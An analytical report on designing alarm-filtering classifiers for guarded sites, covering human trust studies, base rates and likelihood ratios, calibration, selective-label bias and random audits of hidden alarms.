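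In the hiding version, the machine's accuracy setting determined the minimum number of forbidden items missed. When the machine was right 90 per cent of the time, it hid 66 images, which included three of the 30 forbidden items. At 80 per cent accuracy it hid six of the items, and at 70 per cent it hid nine. Any item that a student overlooked in the remaining images would add to these totals.

The number they did overlook is unknown. Zhou left the hiding version out of the performance comparison because hiding some of the images changes the decisions people face and makes the usual measures hard to compare. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on whether students searched the remaining images better when there were fewer of them, which is the main supposed benefit of hiding.

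Zhou asked how much the students trusted each version. At 90 per cent reliability, they rated hiding highest on all five dimensions of the questionnaire, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. At 70 per cent, they found hiding unacceptable and wanted to check every "safe" image themselves. Their trust reasonably followed the machine's accuracy, but the version they trusted most was certain to miss one forbidden item in ten.

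### When the operator can look

The students in the chemical plant could at best pass on the machine's judgement, while an operator with video has separate evidence and can correct it. The strict threshold did well in the experiment by Zirk and colleagues because it stopped people from interfering inconsistently with a signal they couldn't improve on. When operators can improve on the signal, the strict threshold helps less, and it still misses the events that fall below it.

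Wickens and Colcombe provide the closest test of what a stricter threshold does when people can see the evidence. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert drew attention to likely conflicts, but the display showed every aircraft with or without an alert. Twelve pilots had a stricter alert, which made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. Another 12 had a more lenient one, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

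The pilots with the lenient alert detected conflicts much better than the other group (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), although the two alerts were about equally sensitive. If both groups had responded to 5 per cent of harmless aircraft, the lenient group would have missed about 4 per cent of the conflicts and the other group about 40 per cent. The lenient group also made smaller errors on the tracking task, probably because they did not have to watch the display as closely when there was no alert.

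This is the opposite of what Zirk and colleagues found, and the visible traffic is one plausible reason. The groups also consisted of different people, and Wickens and Colcombe admit that they can't fully explain so large a difference. Part of it may come from slower responses, which gave a conflict more time to become obvious. About 70 per cent of the lenient alerts were genuine, so those pilots had little reason to start ignoring them, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems whose alerts are mostly false. However, without a strict alert, the pilot could still see the aircraft, whereas hiding a security alarm would remove the prompt and, in practice, the video as well.

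The three-level alert made tracking slightly worse in the first experiment, and it made detection worse in the second when tracking was difficult. The middle level marked the aircraft that were hardest to judge, so the pilots received the vaguest advice when they most needed help. A classifier's middle grades will tend to fall on hard cases too.

In the example of 100 events, if operators checked as often as people did when Wiczorek and Manzey let them open a picture, and the picture always showed whether an event was genuine, a site would miss about three of the 30 genuine events with the low-threshold binary system and two with the three-stage system. With the strict system, it would still miss seven, even if the operator never made a mistake.

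Video settles fewer doubts than that picture did. Suppose the operator recognizes an intruder in a low-scoring alarm with probability *r*, and that the 34 extra alarms reduce the chance of recognizing one in a higher-scoring alarm by *f*. With six genuine events in the low band and 23 above it, showing every alarm leaves fewer joint misses than hiding if

6*r* > 23*f*

If the operator would recognize half of the low-scoring intruders, showing them is worthwhile as long as the extra work lowers the operator's recognition rate for the other intruders by less than 13 percentage points. If the operator would recognize only one in ten, the limit is under three points.

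When workload is moderate, *f* is probably small, because people in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly kept checking even very unreliable alarms when they had no third task. In an overload, *f* could be very large. An operator who has time for only half of the 68 alarms and checks them in the order they arrive will miss half of the 23, and either hiding or ranking would prevent many of those misses.

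The value of *r* is harder to guess. It will be low if the operator and the classifier find the same events difficult, which may happen if both judge the same video. Zhou designed the X-ray experiment so that the images with uncertain labels were also harder for people to search.

It will also be low if the operator defers to the classifier. Bartlett and McCarley describe two rules people might follow when their own judgement conflicts with an aid's. They might decide by coin toss, or they might side with the aid at a rate equal to its accuracy. An operator who would recognize 80 per cent of low-scoring intruders without advice would respond to 40 per cent of them under the coin-toss rule. Under the second rule, with an aid that is right 93 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 6 per cent, and showing the alarms would prevent almost no misses. However, these rules describe people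 judging ambiguous patterns of dots. An operator who can plainly see a person climbing a fence has little reason to defer to a low score, so deference is more of a danger when the recording is dark or blurred.

Better classifiers strengthen the case for hiding. In Zhou's settings, the machine that was right 70 per cent of the time hid nine forbidden items and showed 21. If people could recognize half of the nine when shown them, showing everything would be better unless it lowered their detection rate on the other items by more than 21 percentage points. The machine that was right 90 per cent of the time hid three and showed 27, so on the same assumption hiding would be better if showing everything lowered that rate by six points. This machine also hid more harmless images, so it saved more work.

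All these limits assume that an intruder's score is random. If an intruder can score low every time, a system that hides low-scoring alarms misses that intruder every time, while an operator who sees the alarm still recognizes the intruder with probability *r*.

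## What a likelihood means when real intrusions are rare

In the chemical plant and X-ray experiments, 30 per cent of events were genuine, whereas a nuclear site may go decades without an attack. This difference need not affect how well a classifier separates intruders from foxes, but it changes what likelihood an accurate label would show. It also weakens several laboratory results on how people respond to alarms.

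### One alarm in 7.3 million

Imagine a site with 200 alarms a day and one intrusion a century, which sets off a single alarm. A century brings about 7.3 million alarms, so before anyone looks at the score, the chance that a given alarm is genuine is about 1 in 7.3 million. Bayes' rule gives the chance once the classifier has scored the alarm:

Odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

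Suppose harmless events outnumber intrusions by 7.3 million to one, and an excellent classifier gives an alarm a score that is 1,000 times more probable for an intrusion than for a harmless event. The chance of an intrusion is then about 1 in 7,300, or 0.014 per cent. For even odds, the likelihood ratio would have to be 7.3 million instead of 1,000. An accurate display in whole percentages would therefore show zero for this alarm and for almost every other.

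The table shows the detector from the 100-event example applied to this site. Only the base rate, the share of all alarms that are genuine, changes.

| Score band | Likelihood ratio | Chance genuine in the experiment | Chance genuine at the site | Alarms a day at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.4 | 88% | 1 in 780,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 1.3 | 50% | 1 in 5.4 million | 46 |
| Low | 0.29 | 18% | 1 in 25 million | 144 |

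Computer security has a similar problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. Yet this network had two intrusions a day and a base rate about 150 times that of the imaginary site.

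Clear video of an intruder is convincing even when intrusions are rare. A picture of a stranger cutting through the inner fence is so improbable without an intrusion that its likelihood ratio may be many millions. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses an invented cargo scanner to show how two stages of evidence combine. The scanner catches 90 of 100 bombs among 10,100 items but also raises 500 false alarms, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are genuine. A better machine then examines those 590 items, much as an operator in an alarm station checks alarms against video. It raises an alarm for 88 bombs and 25 harmless items, so 78 per cent of the final alarms are genuine.

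The rate of one intrusion a century is a guess. If intelligence suggested a 10 per cent chance of an attack this week, the alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would have about a 7 per cent chance of being genuine instead of 0.014 per cent. The probability shown to the operator would depend more on the threat estimate than on what happened at the fence.

### What a display could show instead

A display could show the likelihood that a person caused the alarm. Sandia's classifier estimates something close to this, since it sorts video into "person" and "background". Suppose staff and contractors cause two of the 200 daily alarms. If an alarm's score multiplies the odds of a person by 1,000, the chance that a person caused it is 91 per cent. The operator can use that figure and soon check it against the video.

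Operators may mistake the likelihood that a person caused an alarm for the likelihood that an intruder did. Staff would cause about 73,000 alarms for every one that an intruder caused, and operators who have seen two harmless people a day for years may stop asking who they are. At Y-12, officers mistook intruders' hammering for maintenance work. A low likelihood can also mislead operators, because an intruder crawling under a sheet may not look like a person.

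A likelihood ratio would show the operator how strongly the evidence points to an intrusion, whatever the current threat. A site could estimate it from staged intrusions and ordinary alarms. If 80 of 100 staged intrusions score above some level, but only 58 of a year's 73,000 harmless alarms do, a score above that level is about 1,000 times as probable for an intrusion as for a harmless alarm. If staff cause one in 100 harmless alarms, even a perfect detector of people could multiply the odds of an intrusion by only about 100. The remaining factor of about 10 would have to come from evidence that separates intruders from staff, such as someone climbing a fence in a closed zone.

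Operators could easily misread "1,000 times" as odds of 1,000 to 1 that someone is breaking in, when the odds are 7,300 to 1 against. The ratio leaves out the base rate, as do the hit and correct rejection rates that people used poorly in the experiment by Du and colleagues. Its accuracy also depends on how closely the staged intrusions resemble real ones, and a real intruder may do something that no tester tried.

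A percentile can be calculated without staged intrusions, because it only compares an alarm with past ones. At this site, about one alarm a day would reach the 99.5th percentile. The percentile tells the operator how unusual an alarm is, but it is easy to mistake for a 99.5 per cent chance of an intrusion. Even in a year with no intruders, some alarms will be in the top half per cent.

Percentiles have an advantage where risks differ. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might get worse in cancer patients. When the top 10 per cent of each symptom's scores triggered alarms, 28.5 per cent of the nausea alarms were right, compared with a base rate of 9.2 per cent. A single probability threshold of 41 per cent for all nine symptoms produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, which worsened least often. A site that used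 one probability threshold everywhere could likewise get no alarms from the zones where it least expected intruders.

Named grades could leave out likelihood and state what the operator must do. Grade C might require watching the replay, Grade B also searching the zone with a live camera, and Grade A doing both and sending an officer. Operators would not have to turn a number into a decision, and the site could choose the checks according to how serious a missed intrusion would be. But operators would soon learn that Grade C alarms are harmless and might watch the replay less carefully. Managers might also forget that the grade boundaries depend on a judgement about missed intrusions and leave them unchanged when the threat changed. The experiments on graded alarms gave people the likelihood that an alarm was real, not a check to make, so they give little idea of how well this would work.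 Still, grades are the easiest of these displays to act on and the likelihood that a person is present is the easiest to verify, so combining them seems most promising.

### Calibration without attacks

A probability display is calibrated if its numbers match how often the events happen. Of all the alarms labelled 20 per cent, about 20 per cent should be genuine. A classifier can rank alarms perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if all its probabilities are ten times too high.

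Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the usual ways of measuring calibration. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10 per cent, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of events that occurred. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, which lie on the diagonal if calibration is perfect. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

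Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin × |observed share − average prediction|)

The Brier score averages the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It therefore reflects both the model's calibration and how well it separates events from non-events.

Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia. They then corrected its probabilities with isotonic regression, which maps the network's scores to the observed frequencies using a curve that never decreases. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy stayed just under 80 per cent.

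This worked because it often rains. It can also work for rarer events if there are enough recorded examples. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tested a model that uses a wearable sensor to detect people getting out of bed. Only 2.1 per cent of the 7,978 recordings showed this, but those roughly 170 examples were enough to establish that the average predicted probability (2.0 per cent) was close to the actual rate.

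These measures would be worthless at the imaginary site. A display that showed zero for every alarm would have a calibration error of zero until the first intrusion, and only 0.00000014 after a century with one intrusion. The site also could not check a label such as "1 in 7,300", because ten genuine alarms would take about 1,000 years to arrive. After ten years and 730,000 alarms without an intrusion, the site could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 1 in 240,000 alarms are genuine, a limit 30 times the assumed rate.

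Staged intrusions don't solve this problem, because the site decides how many to stage. Suppose a supplier trains and tests a classifier on equal numbers of staged intrusions and harmless alarms, and the classifier's probabilities are perfectly calibrated for that mixture. An alarm rated at 90 per cent then has a likelihood ratio of 9. At the site, that alarm has about a 1 in 810,000 chance of being genuine.

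The site can check the likelihood that a person caused an alarm, because operators answer that question every day, but it would have to keep checking. Suppose a storm brings 2,000 alarms instead of 200, people still cause only two of them, and the extra alarms have the same mix of scores as the usual non-human ones. An alarm labelled 91 per cent then has only a 50 per cent chance of coming from a person, even though the classifier is no worse. Rain on the lens would probably make the classifier worse too. Snow, summer vegetation, a new camera or an ageing fence sensor can also shift the scores, so a calibration curve fitted in June may be wrong in January.

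Without attacks to learn from, people tend to adjust a system using false alarms alone. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes software that monitored calls to the US emergency number. Between January 2008 and May 2009, the software raised 85 alarms, all false. Public health officials found five a month too many, so the team searched the past alarms for another rule that would reduce the number. The team could tell from those alarms how many false ones a rule would remove, but not whether it would miss a real contamination.

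### Experiments on showing confidence

A study of cybersecurity alerts from January 2026 reports enormous benefits from displaying confidence in the right way, but no analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, used fixed rules to simulate them. One rule represented analysts who see an uncalibrated confidence and trust it too much. It passed an alert on for investigation only if the score was at least 0.7. The rule for the proposed display used calibrated probabilities and a threshold based on costs:

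Threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Chowdhury and Tanvir weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.09. With one of their two classifiers, missed attacks fell from 27,509 under the first rule to 77 under the second, while false alarms rose from 7,681 to 18,007.

Most of this improvement probably comes from lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.09. The result shows why costs matter, but not how analysts would respond to a display, and Chowdhury and Tanvir leave a 40-person trial to future work. Their data also contained tens of thousands of attacks. At the imaginary site, where intrusions are rare, an alarm would need a likelihood ratio of about 730,000 to reach a probability of 0.09, so the same rule would dismiss almost every alarm.

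Experiments with real people have found smaller effects. Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people whether they would cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 others whether they would approve a loan. Calibrating the probabilities made almost no difference to people's trust or to how closely their decisions followed the predictions. Decisions did follow the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the numbers to offset people's tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. In an alarm station, that adjustment would go in the wrong direction, because the researchers' formula would turn a chance of 1 in 7,300 into about 1 in 280,000.

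Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a clearer response to low confidence. They asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI system's help. When the system's stated confidence was below 90 per cent, the clinicians trusted it less and took longer than when it gave no confidence figure. Their diagnoses were slightly less accurate when the stated confidence was higher, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. The evidence is weak because everyone saw the displays in the same order and the images may have differed in difficulty.

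The clinicians' caution may not carry over to alarms, because a low likelihood of intrusion means that the classifier has rated the alarm as harmless. This may lead the operator to look less hard, whereas low confidence in a diagnosis means that the diagnosis is uncertain, which is a reason to look harder.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale).

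What people know about a system's testing may also affect how they respond to its advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time if they had read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent if they had read that testing was still under way. Members of the public of similar age and education changed theirs nearly 12 per cent of the time, whatever they had read about testing. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were responding to the adviser's reputation rather than its accuracy.

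People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out when it was wrong. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. Among those who saw an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten of 50 trials to 87 per cent in the last ten. But when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern.

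Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation in which *c* is the stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person infers from it:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is the weight they give its confidence. Participants adjusted both after each trial. A change in base rate amounts to a change in *b* alone. If half the cases in a test were staged intrusions, correcting its probabilities to the imaginary site's base rate would mean lowering *b* by about 16, whereas participants with the overconfident AI lowered it by about 2.5. They learned immediately whether each answer was right, but operators would almost never see a genuine intrusion, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent.

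### Which laboratory results depend on the base rate

Sensitivity, the hit rate, the order of a ranked list and the share of genuine alarms in each score band do not depend on how common intrusions are. The number of false alarms per hour depends on weather and wildlife, but hardly at all on the number of attacks.

People's willingness to act on an alarm without checking it depends heavily on the base rate. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, responses rose sharply once more than half of the alarms were genuine. The turning point was lower in an earlier experiment they cite, where people responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of alarms were genuine but slowly when only 25 per cent were. Both levels are far higher than a guarded site could reach.

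The best laboratory result for hiding has the same weakness. Users of the strict system tested by Zirk and colleagues answered every alarm when more than two-thirds were genuine. At the imaginary site, the same threshold would leave 56 alarms a day, of which about 1 in 2.6 million would be genuine. Hiding alarms could still save time, but the remaining ones would not be believable.

Checking seems to depend less on the base rate, since the students who could easily check alarms checked them about as often when 10 per cent were genuine as when 70 per cent were. This is encouraging for designs that show every alarm, although 10 per cent is about 700,000 times the imaginary site's rate.

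When intrusions are rare, negative predictive value is useless as a measure of safety because, as Axelsson points out, silence is almost always right, however poor the detector. The first cargo scanner passes ten of the 100 bombs, yet Cazares writes that operators can "rest assured" about the items it passes, because more than 99.8 per cent of them are harmless. At the imaginary site, hiding all the low-band alarms would hide a fifth of the intrusions, even though each of those alarms has only a 1 in 25 million chance of being genuine.

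### Choosing a hiding threshold

When choosing a hiding threshold, a site should therefore look at what share of varied staged intrusions the threshold would hide and how many alarms would be left for the operator. These figures are more informative than the probability of an intrusion or the share of displayed alarms that are genuine, and the site should not base its choice on either of those.

Costs give a rough idea of whether the low band is worth showing. The cost estimates by Bandlow and colleagues imply about $10 million per operator position over ten years. If that pays for one person on duty round the clock, a 45-second check costs about $1.40. Checking the 144 low-band alarms each day would take less than two hours and cost about $75,000 a year. A genuine alarm would appear among them about once in 480 years. If the operator recognized the intruder half the time, each intrusion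 caught would cost about $72 million, or about $15 million if every intruder knew how to score low.

For a site where a successful theft or sabotage could cost billions, both figures favour showing the low band, even if other defences would stop many of the intruders the operator missed. With 2,000 alarms a day instead of 200, the costs would be ten times higher and the low band alone would take up 18 hours of the operator's day, so hiding or ranking would be much easier to justify. The threshold should also change with the threat. A site that normally hides alarms should show more of them when it has reason to expect an attack.

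## How a filter's misses come to light

Operators discover a filter's false alarms every day, when they open a video and see a fox. But if the filter hides an intruder's alarm and nobody opens it, the site's log shows just another apparently harmless event. People can discover that miss only by checking low-scoring alarms or finding the damage afterwards. They can also stage intrusions to see what kinds of intruder the filter would hide.

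### Five senses of "visible"

Someone who says that operators can still see a low-scoring alarm may mean any of five things:

- Recorded: the system keeps an entry for the alarm in a log.
- Retrievable: someone can find the entry and play the video that goes with it.
- Displayed: the alarm appears on the operator's screen without anyone asking for it.
- Looked at: the operator turns to the alarm and opens the video.
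- Assessed: the operator works out what caused the alarm.

The table shows how far a low-scoring alarm gets under each design.

| Design | Recorded | Retrievable | Displayed | Looked at and assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding by deletion | Perhaps as a count | No | No | No |
| Hiding with a list | Yes | Yes | Only in the list | If the operator opens the list and plays the video |
| Ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes, near the bottom | If the operator has time |
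| Grading | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a low grade | If the operator thinks it worth checking |

An alarm can help stop an intruder only if someone assesses it in time. Staff can still learn something about the filter from a retrievable alarm a week later, provided that the video still exists. If the site overwrites its recordings after a few days, staff can count the old alarms but can no longer tell what caused them.

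An operator can fail to assess an alarm that is plainly on the screen. The officer who overlooked the intruders at Y-12 already had them on camera. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* describes two eye-tracking experiments and distinguishes two ways of missing a target. In a "search" error, the person never looks at the target. In a "recognition" error, the person looks at it but doesn't register it. When the researchers marked every place where a target might be, people missed fewer of the faintest targets because they made fewer search errors. By the same logic, a coloured label may get an operator to open the video without making the figure in it any easier to recognize.

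The system's log may not show whether an operator checked an alarm before clearing it. If it stores only the click that clears an alarm, it records the same thing for an operator who watched the replay twice as for one who cleared ten yellow warnings in a row without watching the video. People in the laboratory mostly ignored the lowest grade when they could not check it, so a site that shows every alarm should also record whether anyone opened the video, and for how long.

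### What a site learns from the alarms it checks

In the running example, a site hides the lower half of its 68 alarms and assesses the other 34, of which 23 are genuine. The filter has hidden six of the 29 genuine alarms, but the site's records show 11 false alarms and no misses.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up in court.

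Bank investigators can check only a limited number of fraud alerts, but customers later report some of the fraud that raised none, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). These reports come late, and some customers rarely read their statements. Staff at a guarded site have even less information about misses. They would probably notice a theft or an explosion, but an intruder who came only to study the cameras might leave no trace.

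Medical researchers have worked out how large the resulting error can be. They call it verification bias, and it arises when mainly the patients with a positive test go on to have the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

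| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. Among everyone scanned, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

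This correction requires checking some of the negatives, and when those checks find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the estimate considerably. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would have been 77 per cent. It would have been 87 per cent with one cancer and 100 per cent with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive examination. The corrected results were about as precise as those of a fully checked study of 100 people.

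If nobody ever checks the hidden alarms, there are no results on which to base a correction. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced which cases were labelled. Such adjustments typically give extra weight to checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones, but a filter with a fixed threshold leaves no checked cases below the threshold.

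It does not help much if operators open hidden alarms when they feel suspicious, because those alarms are not typical of the rest. An operator might open one because a guard has just mentioned a noise by the fence, which is a good reason to look but isn't in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who have information missing from the data, and reports that the data can then only narrow the answer to a range.

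A site that assumes its hidden alarms were harmless because nothing went missing is checking them less rigorously than the alarms it displays. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal scan. Only 57 of them had the definitive examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Checking positive results with a better test than negative ones makes the scan look more accurate than it is.

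Ranking and grading reduce the problem but add others. With a ranked list, operators reach the low-scoring alarms on quiet nights but not in storms, so they learn only how the classifier errs in good weather. With grades, an operator may clear a yellow warning as "wind" without opening the video. The site then has a false label that looks like a real assessment, which is worse than no label.

### Retraining on the filter's own choices

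Selective feedback does more harm if the site uses it to change the filter. When the only recorded errors are false alarms, every review gives the site a reason to hide more alarms. The team that monitored emergency calls for water contamination was in this position.

Retraining can also turn a small initial error into a large one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this effect in software that decides where police should patrol. Their model has one officer, two areas, and an urn with red balls for the crimes on record in one area and black balls for those in the other. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

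Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in the first area and 11 per cent in the second. A fair split would give the second area about 52 per cent of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the second area's share approaches 100 per cent. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls the urn started with, so it does not show that the areas are alike.

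Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the data no matter where the officer goes. By the paper's formula, if reports have a tenth of the total weight and the officer's discoveries have the rest, the second area receives 62 per cent of the visits. If both have equal weight, it receives 54 per cent, which is close to fair.

An alarm classifier could go wrong in a similar way. If it scores crawling people slightly too low, operators see few of those alarms, few confirmed examples enter the training data, and the next version may score crawling people even lower. If the site also labels hidden alarms as harmless, it trains the new version to ignore what the old one missed. The police model is only an analogy, because a filter doesn't send a single officer to one of two places, and none of the studies cited here measured the effect in security alarms. But the precautions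 take little effort. A site should never treat a hidden alarm as harmless unless someone has assessed it, and it should test every new version on a fixed set of staged intrusions.

### What a random audit can find

The obvious way to find a filter's misses is to have someone assess a random sample of the hidden alarms. Suppose a site has 200 alarms a day, or 73,000 a year, and its filter hides 70,000 of them. An auditor checks 1,000 of the hidden alarms and finds no intruder.

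If a share *p* of the hidden alarms is genuine, the chance of finding none among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 alarms the bound is 3 in 1,000, so the result is compatible with up to 210 genuine alarms among the 70,000. The audit therefore rules out only totals above 210 a year, and nobody thinks a nuclear site has that many hidden intrusions.

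If only one of the 70,000 alarms is genuine, the sample has a 1 in 70 chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to check 66,500 alarms. At 45 seconds each, that takes 831 hours, compared with 875 hours for all of them, so hiding them would have saved the site hardly any work.

The bound also assumes that the auditor recognizes every intruder. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the same rule to drug trials that recorded no harm, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An auditor who recognizes only half the intruders has in effect checked 500 alarms, so the bound doubles to 420 a year. Auditors who know they are watching low-scoring alarms may well look less carefully. A site could mix recordings of staged intrusions into the sample and count how many the auditor spots.

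Random audits are much better at finding common faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, the auditor needs a sample of about three divided by the share of hidden alarms that the fault affects. Suppose fog inside a camera housing spoils the video for one zone in 20, and the zones produce similar numbers of alarms. The auditor then needs to check about 60 alarms, which takes 45 minutes. A fault that affects one hidden alarm in 100 needs about 300 alarms, or just under four hours.

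An audit can also estimate how often the filter hides alarms caused by people, most of whom will be staff and contractors. Suppose they cause two alarms a day, or 730 a year, and the filter hides a fifth of these. Operators will find 584 people among the displayed alarms, and a sample of 1,000 hidden alarms will contain about two more. Two people in the sample imply about 140 among all the hidden alarms, so the estimate would be that the filter hides 19 per cent of the people it scores. But this estimate is as uncertain as the one for the cancer scan. If the sample contained one person, the estimate would be 11 per cent, and if it contained four, 32 per cent. About one such audit in eight would find nobody. Checking 10,000 alarms would give a usable figure and take 125 hours a year.

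An audit of ordinary alarms can't show how the filter scores a kind of intrusion that nobody has tried, such as someone crawling under a sheet in heavy rain, so the site needs to stage intrusions. The rule of three applies to these tests too, but here it limits a more useful quantity, the share of intrusions that the filter hides. If the filter hides none of 30 varied attempts, the true share could still be about 10 per cent, and if it hides none of 300, about 1 per cent. Spread over 20 zones, 300 tests are only 15 per zone, which leaves a bound of 18 per cent for any single zone. These figures apply only to the kinds of intrusion that the testers thought of. If the operator on duty doesn't know about a test, it also shows how he or she responds to an intruder's alarm that reaches the screen, so the site learns about joint misses as well as filter misses.

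### How long an audit stays valid

An audit measures a filter's past errors, but its current error rate may be different. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that, for payments a bank approves automatically, no amount of past auditing can guarantee the current error rate unless one assumes some limit on how fast it changes. The proof uses two hypothetical cases with identical records up to today. In one, every payment now being approved is fraudulent, and in the other none is. Because the records are identical, any rule based on them makes the same decision in both cases.

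Deng's solution is to state the assumption openly and charge for it. The bank decides in advance how much the error rate could rise per day, and allows automatic approval only if

upper bound from the audits + (possible rise per day × average age of the audits in days) ≤ permitted error rate

In one of Deng's examples, the bank has audited 6,643 payments, with an average age of about 15 days, and found 85 of them fraudulent. The fraud rate is 1.3 per cent, with an upper bound of 1.906 per cent, which is within a 2 per cent limit if the bank assumes the rate does not change over time. If the bank allowed for a rise of even 0.007 percentage points a day, the upper bound would exceed the limit. Over the whole test period on that set of payments, increasing the assumed daily rise from zero to 0.05 percentage points reduced the share of cases the bank could automate from 84 to 5 per cent.

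Auditing more of the automated cases can reduce the total review work. On the same payments, staff had to review 27.0 per cent of all cases when they audited 5 per cent of the automated ones, but 23.2 per cent when they audited 10 per cent, because the additional evidence allowed the bank to automate more. At higher audit rates, the audits added more work than they saved, and total review rose to 29.5 per cent at an audit rate of 20 per cent and 37.6 per cent at 30 per cent. Deng simulated the audits on data that already recorded which payments were fraudulent, so no analyst had to recognize a fraud.

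A guarded site couldn't use the same procedure for intrusions, because a 2 per cent error limit would permit 1,400 genuine alarms among the 70,000 hidden each year. A limit of one in a million would require about three million audits without an error, which is 43 years' worth of hidden alarms. But penalising old evidence makes sense for the faults that audits can find. Fog in a camera can appear overnight, so checking three hidden alarms a day is more useful than checking 1,000 every January, and takes about the same work.

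### Between hiding and showing

Some designs keep low-scoring alarms out of the operator's way without removing them completely. The table shows estimates of how much work each design would add at a site that hides 192 alarms a day (70,000 a year). The estimates assume that a video check takes 45 seconds, reading a line in a list takes 3 seconds and reading a set of counts takes 10 seconds.

| Design | What the operator does | Extra work a day |
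|---|---|---|
| List of hidden alarms | Reads every entry but plays no video | 10 minutes |
| Running count | Reads the counts for all zones once an hour | 4 minutes |
| Dimming | Spot-checks one dimmed alarm in ten | 14 minutes |
| Random promotion | Assesses one hidden alarm in 20 | 7 minutes |
| No hiding | Assesses every alarm | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These are only calculations. None of the studies cited here tested any of the four intermediate designs with operators in a central alarm station, and the evidence comes from reactor crews, naval officers and tax records. A storm that brought ten times as many alarms would also multiply most of the times by ten, when the operator would have the least time to spare.

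At a minimum, a site should give the operator a list of suppressed alarms that can be opened at any time. Reactor operators wanted such a list, and NRC's 2000 review of alarm research counted access to suppressed alarms among the points that recent studies had strengthened most. But the list helps only if the operator has a reason to open it, and an intruder whose alarms all score low doesn't give the operator one.

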